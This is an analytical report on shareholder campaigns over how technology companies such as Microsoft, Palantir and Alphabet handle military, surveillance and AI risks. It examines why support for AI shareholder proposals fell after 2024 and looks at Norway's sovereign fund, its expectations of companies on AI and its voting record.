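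The filers thought the summary inadequate and submitted their proposal again, for reasons given in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026). They had asked about Microsoft's checks on all customers, but the company had investigated one contract. The five-page summary didn't explain how the investigators had worked, and most of the promised steps dated from before the 2025 vote. Above all, a newspaper had found the misuse after Microsoft's own checks had missed it.

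That last objection is strong, though the filers overstate what Microsoft admitted. They write in the 2026 proposal, posted by IPJC, that Microsoft "confirmed claims by The Guardian" about mass surveillance data. Microsoft confirmed only parts of the story and never looked at the data.

The new proposal's 56 filers hold more than $300 million of stock, an average of about $5.4 million each, up from about $1.4 million. The 2026 text also covers American immigration enforcement. The filers cite reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. They also cite internal ethics complaints from Microsoft employees about the agency. Microsoft says it does not believe ICE uses its cloud for mass surveillance.

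### What moved Microsoft

Microsoft cut off the services 71 days before the shareholder vote, so the vote can't have caused the decision. The proposal was already on file when the Guardian published its article, so the board knew that some investors were unhappy. But Microsoft announced no new inquiry in the five weeks after the filing, then announced one nine days after the article.

The Guardian had evidence that the investors lacked. Smith thanked the newspaper and said that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. It also mattered that the Guardian's allegation was specific. The AP's February reporting concerned a broad military partnership, and Microsoft responded with a review that found nothing wrong. The Guardian named a unit and the kind of data it was storing, in breach of an existing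 Microsoft rule. Once Microsoft's own records supported part of the story, the company would have had to explain any failure to enforce its terms.

Employees probably made Microsoft more willing to investigate. They had been warning of the risk since 2024, and the company cited their concerns as one reason for its first review. Smith announced the cutoff in a message to employees. But their protests had not led to a cutoff before the Guardian's article, and Microsoft's response to the protesters was partly hostile. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says the company fired four workers who took part in the protests, and cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had asked the FBI for help tracking protests.

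It is harder to tell when the law influenced Microsoft. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint under the EU's data protection law in December 2025. A coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its contracts on December 7, 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). Both came after the September 2025 cutoff, so neither could have caused it. But the data was stored in the Netherlands, so Microsoft's lawyers could have foreseen a European complaint, and lawyers directed both of the company's investigations.

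The best evidence of investors' influence comes from the month before the 2025 vote. On November 5, Smith told employees about the new reporting channel and said Microsoft was strengthening the reviews it conducts before signing sensitive contracts. Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) explains that the company filed the message with its voting papers the same day because it concerned the due diligence proposal. The company evidently recognised that the changes could affect votes, but this doesn't show that it made them to win votes, since Smith had promised in September to share what the company learned.

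The June 2026 report has a similar history. In August 2025, well before the shareholder vote, Microsoft promised to publish its findings, but it did not finish until June and might have said less if a quarter of the votes had not gone against the board. The report lists shareholders, employees and the public among those who had raised concerns. Judging by these dates, I think the press deserves most of the credit for the cutoff and employees much of the rest, while investors contributed mainly to the follow-up.

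The cutoff may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The digital rights group EFF wrote to Amazon and Google about their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer. If shareholders persuade one cloud company to refuse a customer, the customer may therefore just move to another company they also own shares in.

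### Palantir

Microsoft loses little revenue by refusing a few customers. Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to armed forces, governments and businesses, would lose much more because military and government customers are central to its business. In February 2026 the New York City Comptroller, who oversees five pension systems with about $311 billion, asked Palantir's board to commission an independent review of the company's work for the Department of Homeland Security, including ICE, in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*.

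The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace put a wider request on the ballot for June 3, asking Palantir to publish an assessment of the actual and potential human rights effects of its products. Sister Susan Francois told Global Sisters Report that raising risks that harm both the company and people was "a moral and business imperative".

The proposal got 12.47% of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*. The filers put support among non-insiders at 56% in a statement posted by the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace (2026). Both figures can be right, but only if insiders cast about 78% of all the votes at the meeting. Palantir's founders hold 49.99% of the votes, so if every shareholder had voted, 12.47% of the total would have been only about 25% of the votes outside the founders' control. Insiders could have reached 78% if many small investors didn't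 vote and other insiders held a good many shares, but the two published percentages aren't enough to show whether that happened.

The sisters are seeking co-filers for a new proposal, due by December 25, 2026. A proposal needs 15% of the vote the second time it is voted on to qualify to return. By the filers' figures, that would take about two thirds of non-insider votes at Palantir, so a proposal could win a clear majority of outside investors' votes and still not qualify.

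Some investors have sold their shares instead. Major pension funds in Norway and Switzerland have dropped technology companies that serve the defense industry, such as Palantir, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*.

### Alphabet's dropped pledge

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security.

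Shareholders had no vote on the removal. A company can change a voluntary policy without asking its investors, and by February it was probably too late to file a proposal for Alphabet's June 2025 meeting. Shareholders at that meeting rejected the proposal for a study of AI and human rights.

In April 2026, investors holding about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, less than a thousandth of the company, wrote to it with concerns about how customers use its cloud. At the next annual meeting, no request for a report on AI got more than 12.3% of the vote. The audit committee proposal would not have restored the ban on weapons even if it had passed.

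Google adopted the pledge under pressure from employees and dropped it without a vote, which shows how easily a company can abandon a voluntary limit. Shareholders could ask a company to put such a limit in its bylaws, where it would be harder to remove, but a binding proposal to do so would face the legal objection that it stops directors from doing their job.

Pension funds can also press unlisted developers through the venture capital firms they invest in. The Business and Human Rights Centre's study, carried out with Open MIC and two other groups, linked 182 public and private pension funds to 32 companies whose generative AI has current or possible military uses. Many of the links run through venture capital firms, which need pension money to raise each new fund. The study recommends that pension funds set conditions before they commit money, such as requiring the firm to disclose military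 uses of its companies' AI or to avoid certain investments. This could work better than an advisory vote because the terms would be contractual. But a single pension fund has limited leverage, because a popular venture firm can take money from less demanding investors.

### The companies' case and the votes

Companies usually reply that they already have the checks investors are asking about. Before the 2025 vote, Microsoft's board called its human rights programme "longstanding" and "robust" and said it followed the UN's principles for business, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). In 2019, Amazon's board argued that it knew of no harmful use of Rekognition by police. The absence of reports is weak evidence when a company can't see most of what its customers do, as Microsoft found between May and September 2025.

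Customer privacy is a better argument for Microsoft. A hospital or bank would hesitate to store its records with a cloud company that opened files to look for misuse. Privacy therefore limits what any due diligence can find, and shareholders who want more inspection should say how much customer privacy they would give up for it. But privacy is a weaker reason to refuse the report, because Microsoft could use it to explain what it can't see and how it handles the remaining risk.

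Some investors objected to the proposal's politics. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, said the proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. In a release celebrating the result, ADL (2025) described it as a demand for conflict-specific due diligence targeting Israel. The request covers every customer and names no country, but Israel dominates the examples in the 2026 supporting statement, so an investor could reasonably suspect that the filers care more about one customer than about the due diligence process.

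Limits can also hurt a developer's business. The Business and Human Rights Centre reports that the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over its safeguards, which threatened its eligibility for government contracts. Developers can lose business by accepting military work too. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% after OpenAI's defense partnership. Neither example shows which policy is more profitable over several years, and investors can request a report without choosing between them.

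Proposals about government customers have kept more support than most. An earlier request at Microsoft for an independent report on government and defense customers got 20.43% of the vote, according to PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*. At the 2025 meeting, the due diligence proposal got about twice the vote of the proposal for a training data report and about three times the vote of the one on oil and gas. The highest vote of all, 27.48%, went to a request about data centers in countries with poor human rights records, according to PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots at Microsoft Corporation*.

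The Guardian's story must have helped the due diligence proposal, since it gave investors the clear problem that SHARE's proposal at Alphabet lacked. But the data center proposal did slightly better without a comparable scandal. Both proposals connect a harm to a named government and to rules Microsoft says it already follows, and investors can point to fines, boycotts and lost staff in support of either. An asset manager can support them without taking a view on how fast the company should build AI.

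ISS's recommendation may be just as important. Cooley found that social proposals got much higher votes when ISS supported them, and ISS supported the due diligence proposal in 2025. This year ISS and Glass Lewis both oppose two human rights requests that concern Israel, and the refiled proposal is very probably one of them. If it still gets about a quarter of the vote on December 8, investors are backing it for reasons other than ISS's recommendation. If it gets less than 15%, Microsoft could keep it off the next ballot.

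## Why support for AI proposals has fallen since 2024

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Environmental and social proposals in general also lost support, though less of it. Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, gives the averages that ISS calculated for American companies at the end of each June:

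| Average support | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (Glass Lewis) | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| AI proposals at all companies (Mishra) | | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| All environmental and social proposals (Mishra) | 15.5% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| The same, without those from opponents of ESG (Mishra) | | 14.3% | 15.2% |

In 2024, AI proposals at the three companies won more support than the average environmental or social proposal, but by 2026 they won less. Most of the fall came between the 2024 and 2025 meetings.

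Investors have not turned against shareholder proposals in general. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support across all proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026. Morningstar (2026) found that support for environmental and social proposals stopped falling that year, although the number that went to a vote fell 39%, to 147.

### Low averages and strong votes

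Support looks much stronger in Majority Action's count for 2025. Of the 18 AI proposals that went to a vote, 8 won more than 20% independent support, and 5 of those won more than 30%.

Both sets of figures can be right, because Glass Lewis's average includes the founders' votes. At Alphabet, reported support of 8% is about 20% of the independent vote. An average also falls when a few proposals with very little support are added, even if the number of proposals above 20% stays the same. Ten of Majority Action's 18 proposals fell short of 20%.

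Large technology companies account for much of the strong support that remains. Stewart (2026), in *Sustainability*, counted only 30 environmental and social proposals that won at least 30% of independent votes at American companies in the year to June 2025, compared with more than 100 in each of the previous five years. Thirteen of the 30 concerned social questions other than lobbying and political spending, and eight of those thirteen were at Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft.

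Hong, who covered a wider range of companies for ISS, found that support for most AI proposals had fallen less sharply by mid-2025 than support for environmental and social proposals generally. This finding is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than half at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, unless the proposals at those three companies had also changed.

### The same requests a year later

When filers resubmit the same request, any change in the vote is more likely to come from the investors than from the proposal. Support for Amazon's climate proposal fell from 20.1% to 18.4% between 2025 and 2026, and support for the training data proposal barely changed at Alphabet or Meta. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) puts average support for the climate requests at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 10.9%, up from 10.5%.

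Glass Lewis and Westcott between them report ten results for AI proposals at the three companies in 2026:

| Request | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate goals and data centers | 7.4% | 18.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 12.3% | | 10.2% |
| Misinformation | 9.3% | | |
| Surveillance and censorship | 6% | | |
| Board oversight or advisory council | 3.7% | 0.001% | |
| Water use | 1.5% | | |

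These ten proposals average 7.6% support, so they are very probably the ones behind Glass Lewis's figure. The five in the first two rows average 11.0%. If Westcott's 2025 figure covers the same three companies, those five requests averaged 10.8% a year earlier. The other five proposals average 4.1%. Investors therefore supported the repeated requests as much as before, and the overall average fell because the other proposals on the ballot were less popular.

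One of the ten proposals probably shouldn't be counted. Westcott mentions a proposal made from the floor of Amazon's meeting, which appears to be the one for an advisory council on AI that received 0.001% support. If so, few shareholders had a practical way to vote for it. Without it, average support would be 8.4%.

More prescriptive requests pulled average support down. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Tonello, 2026) reports that proposals about the effects of AI on water, energy, climate goals and data practices averaged between 10% and 22% support across the market, while those seeking new oversight structures or broader rules for responsible AI got between 0% and 4% if they reached a vote. Without the two oversight proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the average for those companies would have been 9.0%, closing most of the gap with the 2025 figure.

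It is less clear that proposals in general have become more prescriptive. BlackRock gave prescriptiveness as a reason for about 28% of its votes against environmental and social proposals in each of the past three years.

Conservative filers explain the fall in support for environmental and social proposals between 2025 and 2026, but not the fall for AI proposals. According to Westcott, they submitted 37% of all environmental and social proposals in 2026, up from 24%. Mishra puts average support for proposals from opponents of ESG at about 1.6%, and excluding them, average environmental and social support rose. But conservative groups wrote both training data proposals, which were among the best-supported AI requests of the year. The three conservative proposals among the ten averaged 8.0%, against 7.4% for the other seven, even though Inspire Investing's water proposal at Alphabet received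 only 1.5%.

Average support also depends on which companies' ballots the proposals are on. If a quarter of outside investors support every AI proposal, each one gets about 25% at Amazon but only about 10% at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders vote against it. Average support would then be 20% in a year with two proposals at Amazon and one at Meta, but 12.5% in a year with one at Amazon and five at the other two companies, even if investors' views stayed the same. In 2026, eight of the ten proposals were at Alphabet or Meta. Amazon had left seven of thirteen proposals off its ballot, including one on responsible AI.

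This could also explain part of the much larger fall in 2025, but how much is unclear because Glass Lewis publishes only a combined average for the three companies. Support for the training data proposal suggests that this factor mattered. The proposal got 36.2% at Microsoft in December 2024 and about 31% of independent votes at Alphabet the following June, a much smaller difference than the fall in the average. Support at Microsoft then dropped to 13.4% in December 2025, so some investors did change their votes, at least at Microsoft.

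### The large managers had already left

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street supported a good many environmental and social proposals in 2021 and 2022 and very few by 2024:

| Voting year | BlackRock (worldwide) | Vanguard (US) | State Street |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | over 40% | | nearly 30% (worldwide) |
| 2022 | 21% | 12% | |
| 2023 | 7% | 2% | |
| 2024 | 4% | 0% | 7% (US) |
| 2025 | 2% | 0% | 7% (US) |
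| 2026 | 0.3% | | |

The BlackRock figures up to 2025 come from ESG Dive, which also reports that Vanguard rejected all 400 proposals in 2024 and all 261 in 2025. Vanguard's earlier rates are from The Standard's *Vanguard joins BlackRock cuts support for shareholder items on climate social issues*, and State Street's are from the Society for Corporate Governance's *State Street reports on 2025 stewardship activity* (2026). The firms' figures cover different periods and places, and support rates also depend on which proposals are counted. Georgeson's *2025 investor voting report*, for example, puts State Street's support for social proposals in 2025 at about 15.6%.

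The timing rules out these three managers as the cause of the fall in 2025. BlackRock casts about a tenth of the votes at a company like Microsoft, so when it cut its support from 4% of proposals to 2%, the average vote fell by about 0.2 percentage points. Vanguard already supported none. Their retreat explains why support for AI proposals was low to begin with, and why it is hard for even a popular one to win more than a third of the vote.

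Stewart found that the ten largest American managers made their biggest cuts in support for the better-supported proposals in the year to June 2024, and that the next ten largest followed a year later. In a second study, *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), Stewart averaged the votes of fifty American managers, giving each firm equal weight. Average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 30.8% in 2023 to 23.5% in 2024 and 16.0% in 2025.

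ISS changed its advice even more abruptly. According to Westcott, it recommended 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. Excluding proposals from conservative groups, the figures are 55%, 13% and 18%. In Cooley's figures for 2026, social proposals that ISS recommended got 24 points more support than those it opposed. If ISS's advice caused that whole gap, the drop from 43% to 10% would lower average support by about eight points. Average support fell by about five, so ISS's change could explain the whole decline even if its advice caused only three fifths of the gap.

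Mishra, who works for ISS's parent company, says that more of the recent proposals were prescriptive or unlikely to increase long-term value. That may be true, but ISS went from supporting most of the proposals to opposing most of them in a single year. The proposals can hardly have changed that much so quickly, so ISS must also have become stricter.

ISS's recommendations also fit the 2026 results at Alphabet. ISS supported the training data proposal, which got 12.3% of the vote, and opposed the ones on misinformation, surveillance and board oversight, which got between 3.7% and 9.3%.

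### Better disclosure, and enthusiasm for AI

When Vanguard's support fell to 2% in 2023, it said many proposals had become unnecessary because companies were publishing more. Mishra and Tonello make similar points about large companies today. This is a reasonable explanation for climate proposals, since companies have spent years expanding their climate reports. It may also explain why Inspire's proposal on Alphabet's water use received 1.5% of the vote, since Alphabet had already published a supplement about its water commitments.

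There is only weak evidence that support for AI proposals in general fell because companies were already addressing investors' concerns. Support for the repeated proposal on training data at Alphabet and Meta didn't fall, which suggests that the companies hadn't published enough to satisfy their investors. Support for a proposal about water risks at the data center company Digital Realty rose from 10.4% in 2025 to 22.5% in 2026. BlackRock hasn't relied more on this argument over time either. It said the company already had a process for managing the risk in 55% of its rejections in the year to June 2024, 61% the next year and 51% the year after.

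Any reluctance investors developed to challenge companies that were making them money is a poor explanation for the votes so far, because support for repeated requests held steady through 2026 and none of those requests asked a company to build less. Investors are nonetheless enthusiastic about AI. Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutions, with more than $17 trillion between them, in which 96% said they were investing in it. Some hedge funds now press companies to adopt AI faster. Westcott reports that Irenic Capital urged Snap to use more AI to cut costs, and that Snap later announced it would lay off 16% of its staff and expand its use of AI. This enthusiasm would be a serious obstacle to a proposal for restraint.

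### The campaign against ESG

The political campaign against ESG investing began before most AI proposals existed. A 2021 Texas law told state funds to withdraw from financial firms that officials judged to be boycotting oil and gas companies. Texas put BlackRock on its list of these firms in 2022, and in March 2024 a Texas fund that supports public schools withdrew about $8.5 billion from BlackRock. The state took BlackRock off the list in 2025, after the company had left two climate groups.

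Republican attorneys general also investigated climate alliances of banks, insurers and asset managers. Many members left, and Westcott says the alliances eventually dissolved or largely abandoned their work. Vanguard had quit one in 2022. In early 2024, BlackRock largely stepped back from Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses companies over climate change, and State Street left it. A 2024 report from a Republican-led congressional committee found that both firms had been wary of joining because of competition law and the risk to their reputations, according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026).

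Federal pressure grew after President Trump returned to office. An investor with more than 5% of a company can report its stake on a short form if it doesn't intend to influence control, and must otherwise file a much longer one. In February 2025 the SEC made it harder for managers that press companies on environmental and social issues to use the short form. BlackRock and Vanguard responded by temporarily holding fewer meetings with companies. In October 2026 the SEC ended a year-long investigation of Climate Action 100+ without charges, but warned that a manager that joined such a campaign could lose the right to use the short form. All the votes in this section took place before that warning.

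Conservative groups also file shareholder proposals. They filed 152 in 2026, up 13% in a year, and Cooley found that 28% of proposals from opponents of ESG went to technology companies. In many of their proposals, the groups ask a company to justify its climate or diversity spending by its financial return. These proposals get very few votes, but the National Center for Public Policy Research still reached settlements with five companies, including Chevron and PepsiCo. Most of the five agreed to say more about the financial analysis behind their sustainability spending.

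ExxonMobil took a more aggressive approach in January 2024. It skipped the SEC staff's review and sued Arjuna Capital and Follow This, a Dutch group that files climate proposals at oil companies, in federal court in Texas. The two had asked Exxon to cut emissions faster, including emissions from the fuel it sells. Exxon argued that the request concerned ordinary business and that earlier versions had won too few votes to be resubmitted.

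Arjuna and Follow This withdrew the proposal within weeks, but Exxon continued the lawsuit. In May the judge dismissed the claim against Follow This because the court had no jurisdiction over the Dutch group, but let the case against Arjuna continue. Arjuna then promised not to file another proposal on Exxon's emissions, and in June the judge dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. Exxon never got a ruling that the proposal was improper, but it had shown that a filer could face months of litigation even after withdrawing its proposal.

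There is little sign in the filing totals that the lawsuit against Arjuna, one of the first firms to file AI proposals, discouraged others. Tonello counts 19 AI proposals filed in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. In any case, a lawsuit against a filer mainly affects which proposals get written, and doesn't give other investors a reason to vote against the ones that reach the ballot.

### Whether politics changed the votes

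The best evidence that politics changed votes comes from comparing American asset managers with European ones, since both vote on the same proposals at the same companies. Stewart found that, on proposals that won at least 30% of independent votes, support from twenty American managers fell from 42% to 31% between 2023 and 2025, while support from eighteen European managers fell only from 94% to 91%. Weaker proposals or better disclosure should have lowered support in both groups. Stewart thinks political and regulatory action in the United States probably contributed, and Mishra lists fear of a "politically motivated backlash" among the reasons some investors pulled back.

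Across all shareholder proposals at large companies, however, the eight European managers cut their support from 60.3% to 46.7% over the same period, and the fifty American managers cut theirs from 33.1% to 25.2%. Both declines were about a quarter, which suggests that the average proposal had become less attractive to investors on both continents.

Managers also face pressure from clients who want more support for climate action. In 2025 New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, urged the city's pension boards to consider dropping BlackRock, Fidelity and PanAgora, according to Governance Intelligence's *A material focus* (2026). BlackRock still voted for fewer environmental and social proposals the following year.

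Support for AI proposals almost certainly fell between 2025 and 2026 because of changes in which requests reached the ballot and at which companies. The larger fall the year before probably came from both a similar change in the ballot and a real loss of support from ISS and from managers below the top ten. Politics probably explains some of that loss, but nobody has shown how much. The explanation with the least evidence is that disclosure has improved.

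### The critics' case and the reply

Critics of these proposals see the fall in support as investors going back to their proper purpose, which is to earn a return for people saving for retirement. In their view, a manager who votes savers' shares for a social cause is using their money to pursue someone else's politics. Trump's 2025 order on proxy advisers describes the advisers' aims as "radical politically-motivated agendas." Zepralka and colleagues quote Hester Peirce, then an SEC commissioner, who wanted the agency to protect investors from having "their resources diverted" to proposals that aren't meant to maximise the company's value.

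Peirce also wanted filers to have a meaningful economic stake, which is a fair point about incentives. All shareholders pay for the lawyers and executives who deal with a proposal, while a filer with $2,000 of Microsoft stock bears almost none of the cost and gets all of the publicity. If most proposals then lose badly, critics can reasonably question whether the other shareholders benefited from the spending.

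Supporters reply that the risks are financial. Follow This points out that BlackRock has never published an analysis showing that votes for climate proposals would harm its clients' long-term interests, and that Legal & General, a British manager with comparable duties to its clients, supported 42% of climate proposals in the same period. Legal & General's record shows that a manager can support such proposals and still consider itself bound to seek returns, but not that the votes raised returns. Majority Action also says that British and European law gives managers more room to consider ESG.

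A better reply is that shareholders already distinguish between proposals, as the critics want. They gave less than 2% support to most proposals from ESG's opponents and about 15% to the others, and they distinguished just as sharply among AI proposals.

The critics' argument would be much stronger against a proposal for restraint, because a paused model would cost shareholders far more than a report.

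## Norway's sovereign fund and its expectations on AI

The largest American managers now vote against nearly every environmental and social shareholder proposal. Norway's sovereign fund still supports some, and it has published what it expects of companies that build AI. Its record is reasonable evidence of how far a large investor will go when it is willing to act.

The Government Pension Fund Global invests Norway's oil and gas income abroad. Norges Bank Investment Management, a division of the central bank, runs it. The fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion) on June 30, 2026, with 72.1% in shares, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG returns record high 9.4% on its investments in H1 2026* (2026). It owns about 1.5% of all listed shares, across about 7,200 companies, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*.

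Norway's finance ministry writes the fund's mandate. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* states the fund's objective as the highest possible return after costs, at an acceptable level of risk. The fund must invest responsibly within that objective, and the mandate includes a long-term goal that the companies the fund invests in become compatible with net zero greenhouse gas emissions. The report describes no such goal for AI. The ministry also chooses the fund's benchmark index, and the fund buys most of what is in it, including shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX.

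Since 2021 the fund has published its votes five days before each meeting, whereas BlackRock discloses its votes only afterwards. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2024* describes a study of this practice by two academics and one of the fund's employees. When the fund announced that it would vote against a proposal, total opposition rose by about three percentage points on average. Companies also replaced more directors in the two years after elections in which the fund had opposed proposals. The fund doesn't coordinate its votes with other investors, so announcing them early is one of the few ways it can influence a result beyond voting its own shares.

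### The 2023 view on responsible AI

The fund set out its position on AI in August 2023, in a paper by its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, its chief governance and compliance officer, Carine Smith Ihenacho, and her team. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho expect AI to bring great opportunities but also "severe and uncharted risks", both to companies and to the people they affect. They group the fund's expectations under three heads:

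- **Board accountability.** The board answers for how the company develops and uses AI. It should have enough expertise for the company's exposure, oversee a written AI policy, and weigh competitive deployment against risks to people and society.
- **Transparency and explainability.** The company should be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested its systems, and how they align with human values and intent. It should tell people when they are dealing with AI and give auditors or regulators enough information to check a system.
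- **Risk management.** The company should study a system's limits and what would happen if it failed, keep humans in effective control, and have outsiders verify and audit its systems. AI that could pose "particularly severe risks" needs "additional controls" during development as well as deployment.

None of these expectations mentions frontier models (the most capable ones), losing control of an AI system, pausing development, or test results that should lead a company to withhold a model. "Human oversight and control" comes closest to addressing loss of control, but the example Smith Ihenacho gave in The Star's *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023) was of a person refused a loan who wants to know how the algorithm works.

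The sentence on additional controls is the most useful for an investor who wants restraint, because a rule against releasing a model that fails a safety test is an additional control. However, the fund doesn't say what the controls should be, who decides that a risk is severe, or what a company should do if the controls don't work, so any developer with a safety team could say that it complies.

The fund is clearer about regulation. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho think that a diversified investor will benefit from comprehensive rules on AI, and they note that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body. If the rules bound every developer, no company would have to hold back alone. But the fund does little to bring about such rules. It doesn't lobby or meet foreign governments. It answered 34 public consultations in 2025, and it lists their subjects as company reporting, governance,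 shareholder rights, climate and nature.

The fund had not updated the paper by July 2026, although AI systems had become far more capable. It has repeated some of the main points in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests*, one of ten documents that set out its formal expectations of companies, none of which is devoted to AI. Consumer protection is a sensible heading for chatbots that mislead customers or leak their data, but it doesn't suit a system that could harm people who never bought it. The placement matters because the fund judges shareholder proposals partly by comparing companies with its published expectations, and it has not asked developers to have a release threshold.

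### Talks with companies

The fund raised AI at more than 600 company meetings in 2023, according to Responsible Investor's *NBIM books €880m profit from ESG risk divestments*. It also sent its view on AI to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings. In Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024), Smith Ihenacho said talks with technology companies were mostly about governance: "Is the board involved? Do you have a proper policy on AI?" A company like Microsoft can answer yes to both questions regardless of what its policy requires.

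Norges Bank Investment Management's *Thematic dialogues in 2024* lists two continuing programmes of talks with companies about AI. One covered 15 companies that develop AI or use it in consumer businesses, and the other covered 11 in drugs and health care. In both, the fund wanted to explain its view, learn how the companies governed AI, and encourage them to look for and manage risks to business, people and society.

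The fund has published very little about the results. Its 2024 report charts progress toward its objectives in the technology and consumer talks, but the entry doesn't name the companies or describe any changes they made. The 2025 report counts 422 meetings on climate change, 369 on staff and working conditions and 16 on data privacy, but gives no count for AI. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Engaging with companies* no longer lists thematic dialogues, the type that included the AI talks. The fund may still discuss AI with boards, since it recorded hundreds of meetings under "other" topics, but outsiders can't tell what came of the 26 dialogues.

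The fund's work on climate is better documented than its work on AI. In its 2025 report, Norges Bank Investment Management examined 59 companies that it had urged to adopt net zero targets. About ten of them (17%) set science-based targets between 2021 and 2025, compared with 2% to 16% in groups of companies the fund had not approached. The fund concludes that its talks can play a role, but acknowledges that companies set targets for many reasons. The evidence is weak, since one comparison group did nearly as well. An environmental group that reviewed 23 of the fund's votes has also accused it of failing to meet its climate ambitions, according to a Reuters story carried by KFGO. The difficulty of finding an effect on climate, where the fund has a goal in its mandate and years of data, is a reason not to assume that its AI talks changed much.

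### Votes on AI proposals

The fund supported 73 environmental and social proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before, according to IPE (2026). That was 23% of those it voted on, compared with 34% in 2024. The fund blamed a decline in the quality of the proposals. It was still far more supportive than BlackRock, which backed almost none.

These are the fund's votes on requests related to AI, or to how customers use the companies' technology, at four meetings:

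| Meeting | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | AI misinformation; countries with human rights concerns | Weapons development |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | AI misinformation; countries with human rights concerns | Training data; AI for oil and gas; weapons development |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots; human rights due diligence | Training data; data centers and climate |
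| Alphabet, 2026 | Customer data privacy; AI misinformation | AI in the audit committee's charter; training data; data centers and climate; water |

Less detail is available for Amazon. In its 2024 report, Norges Bank Investment Management counts five votes against Amazon's board, all under "sustainability reporting", but does not list the proposals.

The fund explains its votes using a set of standard paragraphs. When it supported a misinformation report at Microsoft in 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management said that it considers well-founded requests for reasonable disclosure where a company's own disclosure doesn't meet its needs as a financial investor. Its usual reason for voting against a proposal is that it sees no "significant gaps" in how the company manages or reports the risk. It gave a different reason for rejecting the 2024 request about AI for oil and gas, saying that it didn't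 consider the subject material for Microsoft's industry.

The fund's votes on two topics fit poorly with its own view of AI. The fund wants companies to explain how they trained their systems, but it opposed a report on training data at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. It also opposed adding AI to the duties of Alphabet's audit committee, even though it puts board accountability first and Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from a committee charter only months earlier. Norges Bank Investment Management explained both Alphabet votes with the same "significant gaps" paragraph it used for a proposal on water. The votes don't contradict the fund's view outright, since a board can oversee AI without a line in a charter. But the fund didn't say why it considered Alphabet's oversight and data practices good enough.

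The fund's votes show that it makes its own decisions. It buys research from ISS and Glass Lewis, but at Alphabet it voted against ISS's recommendations on the proposals for reports about training data, misinformation and customers' surveillance.

Proposal 11, on surveillance, gave the fund an unusually good chance to influence other investors. More than 40 investors supported the proposal. They wanted Alphabet to report on how weak oversight could let governments use its cloud and AI for surveillance, censorship and targeting, and they cited its $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported the day before the vote that the fund would support the proposal. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the coalition, said the fund's support showed that the concern went beyond "Zevin and a handful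 of investors picking on Alphabet".

The proposal got 6% of the vote, or about 15% of the votes the founders didn't control. If the fund owned 1.5% of Alphabet's Class A shares, its own votes made up about 0.7 percentage points of the 6%. We can't know how the proposal would have done without the fund's announcement, but the announcement didn't persuade many large investors to vote against ISS's advice. The three-point effect in the fund's study came from cases in which the fund opposed something, and may not apply when it supports a shareholder's request.

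Founders' extra votes reduce the fund's influence at many companies besides Alphabet. Universal Asset Owners (2026), a newsletter, calculated that 11.3% of the fund's equity portfolio, or $188 billion, is in companies where it holds a smaller share of the votes than of the capital. At SpaceX, it has 0.05% of the shares and 0.01% of the votes. The fund votes for equal voting rights wherever they come up, including at Alphabet and Meta in 2026.

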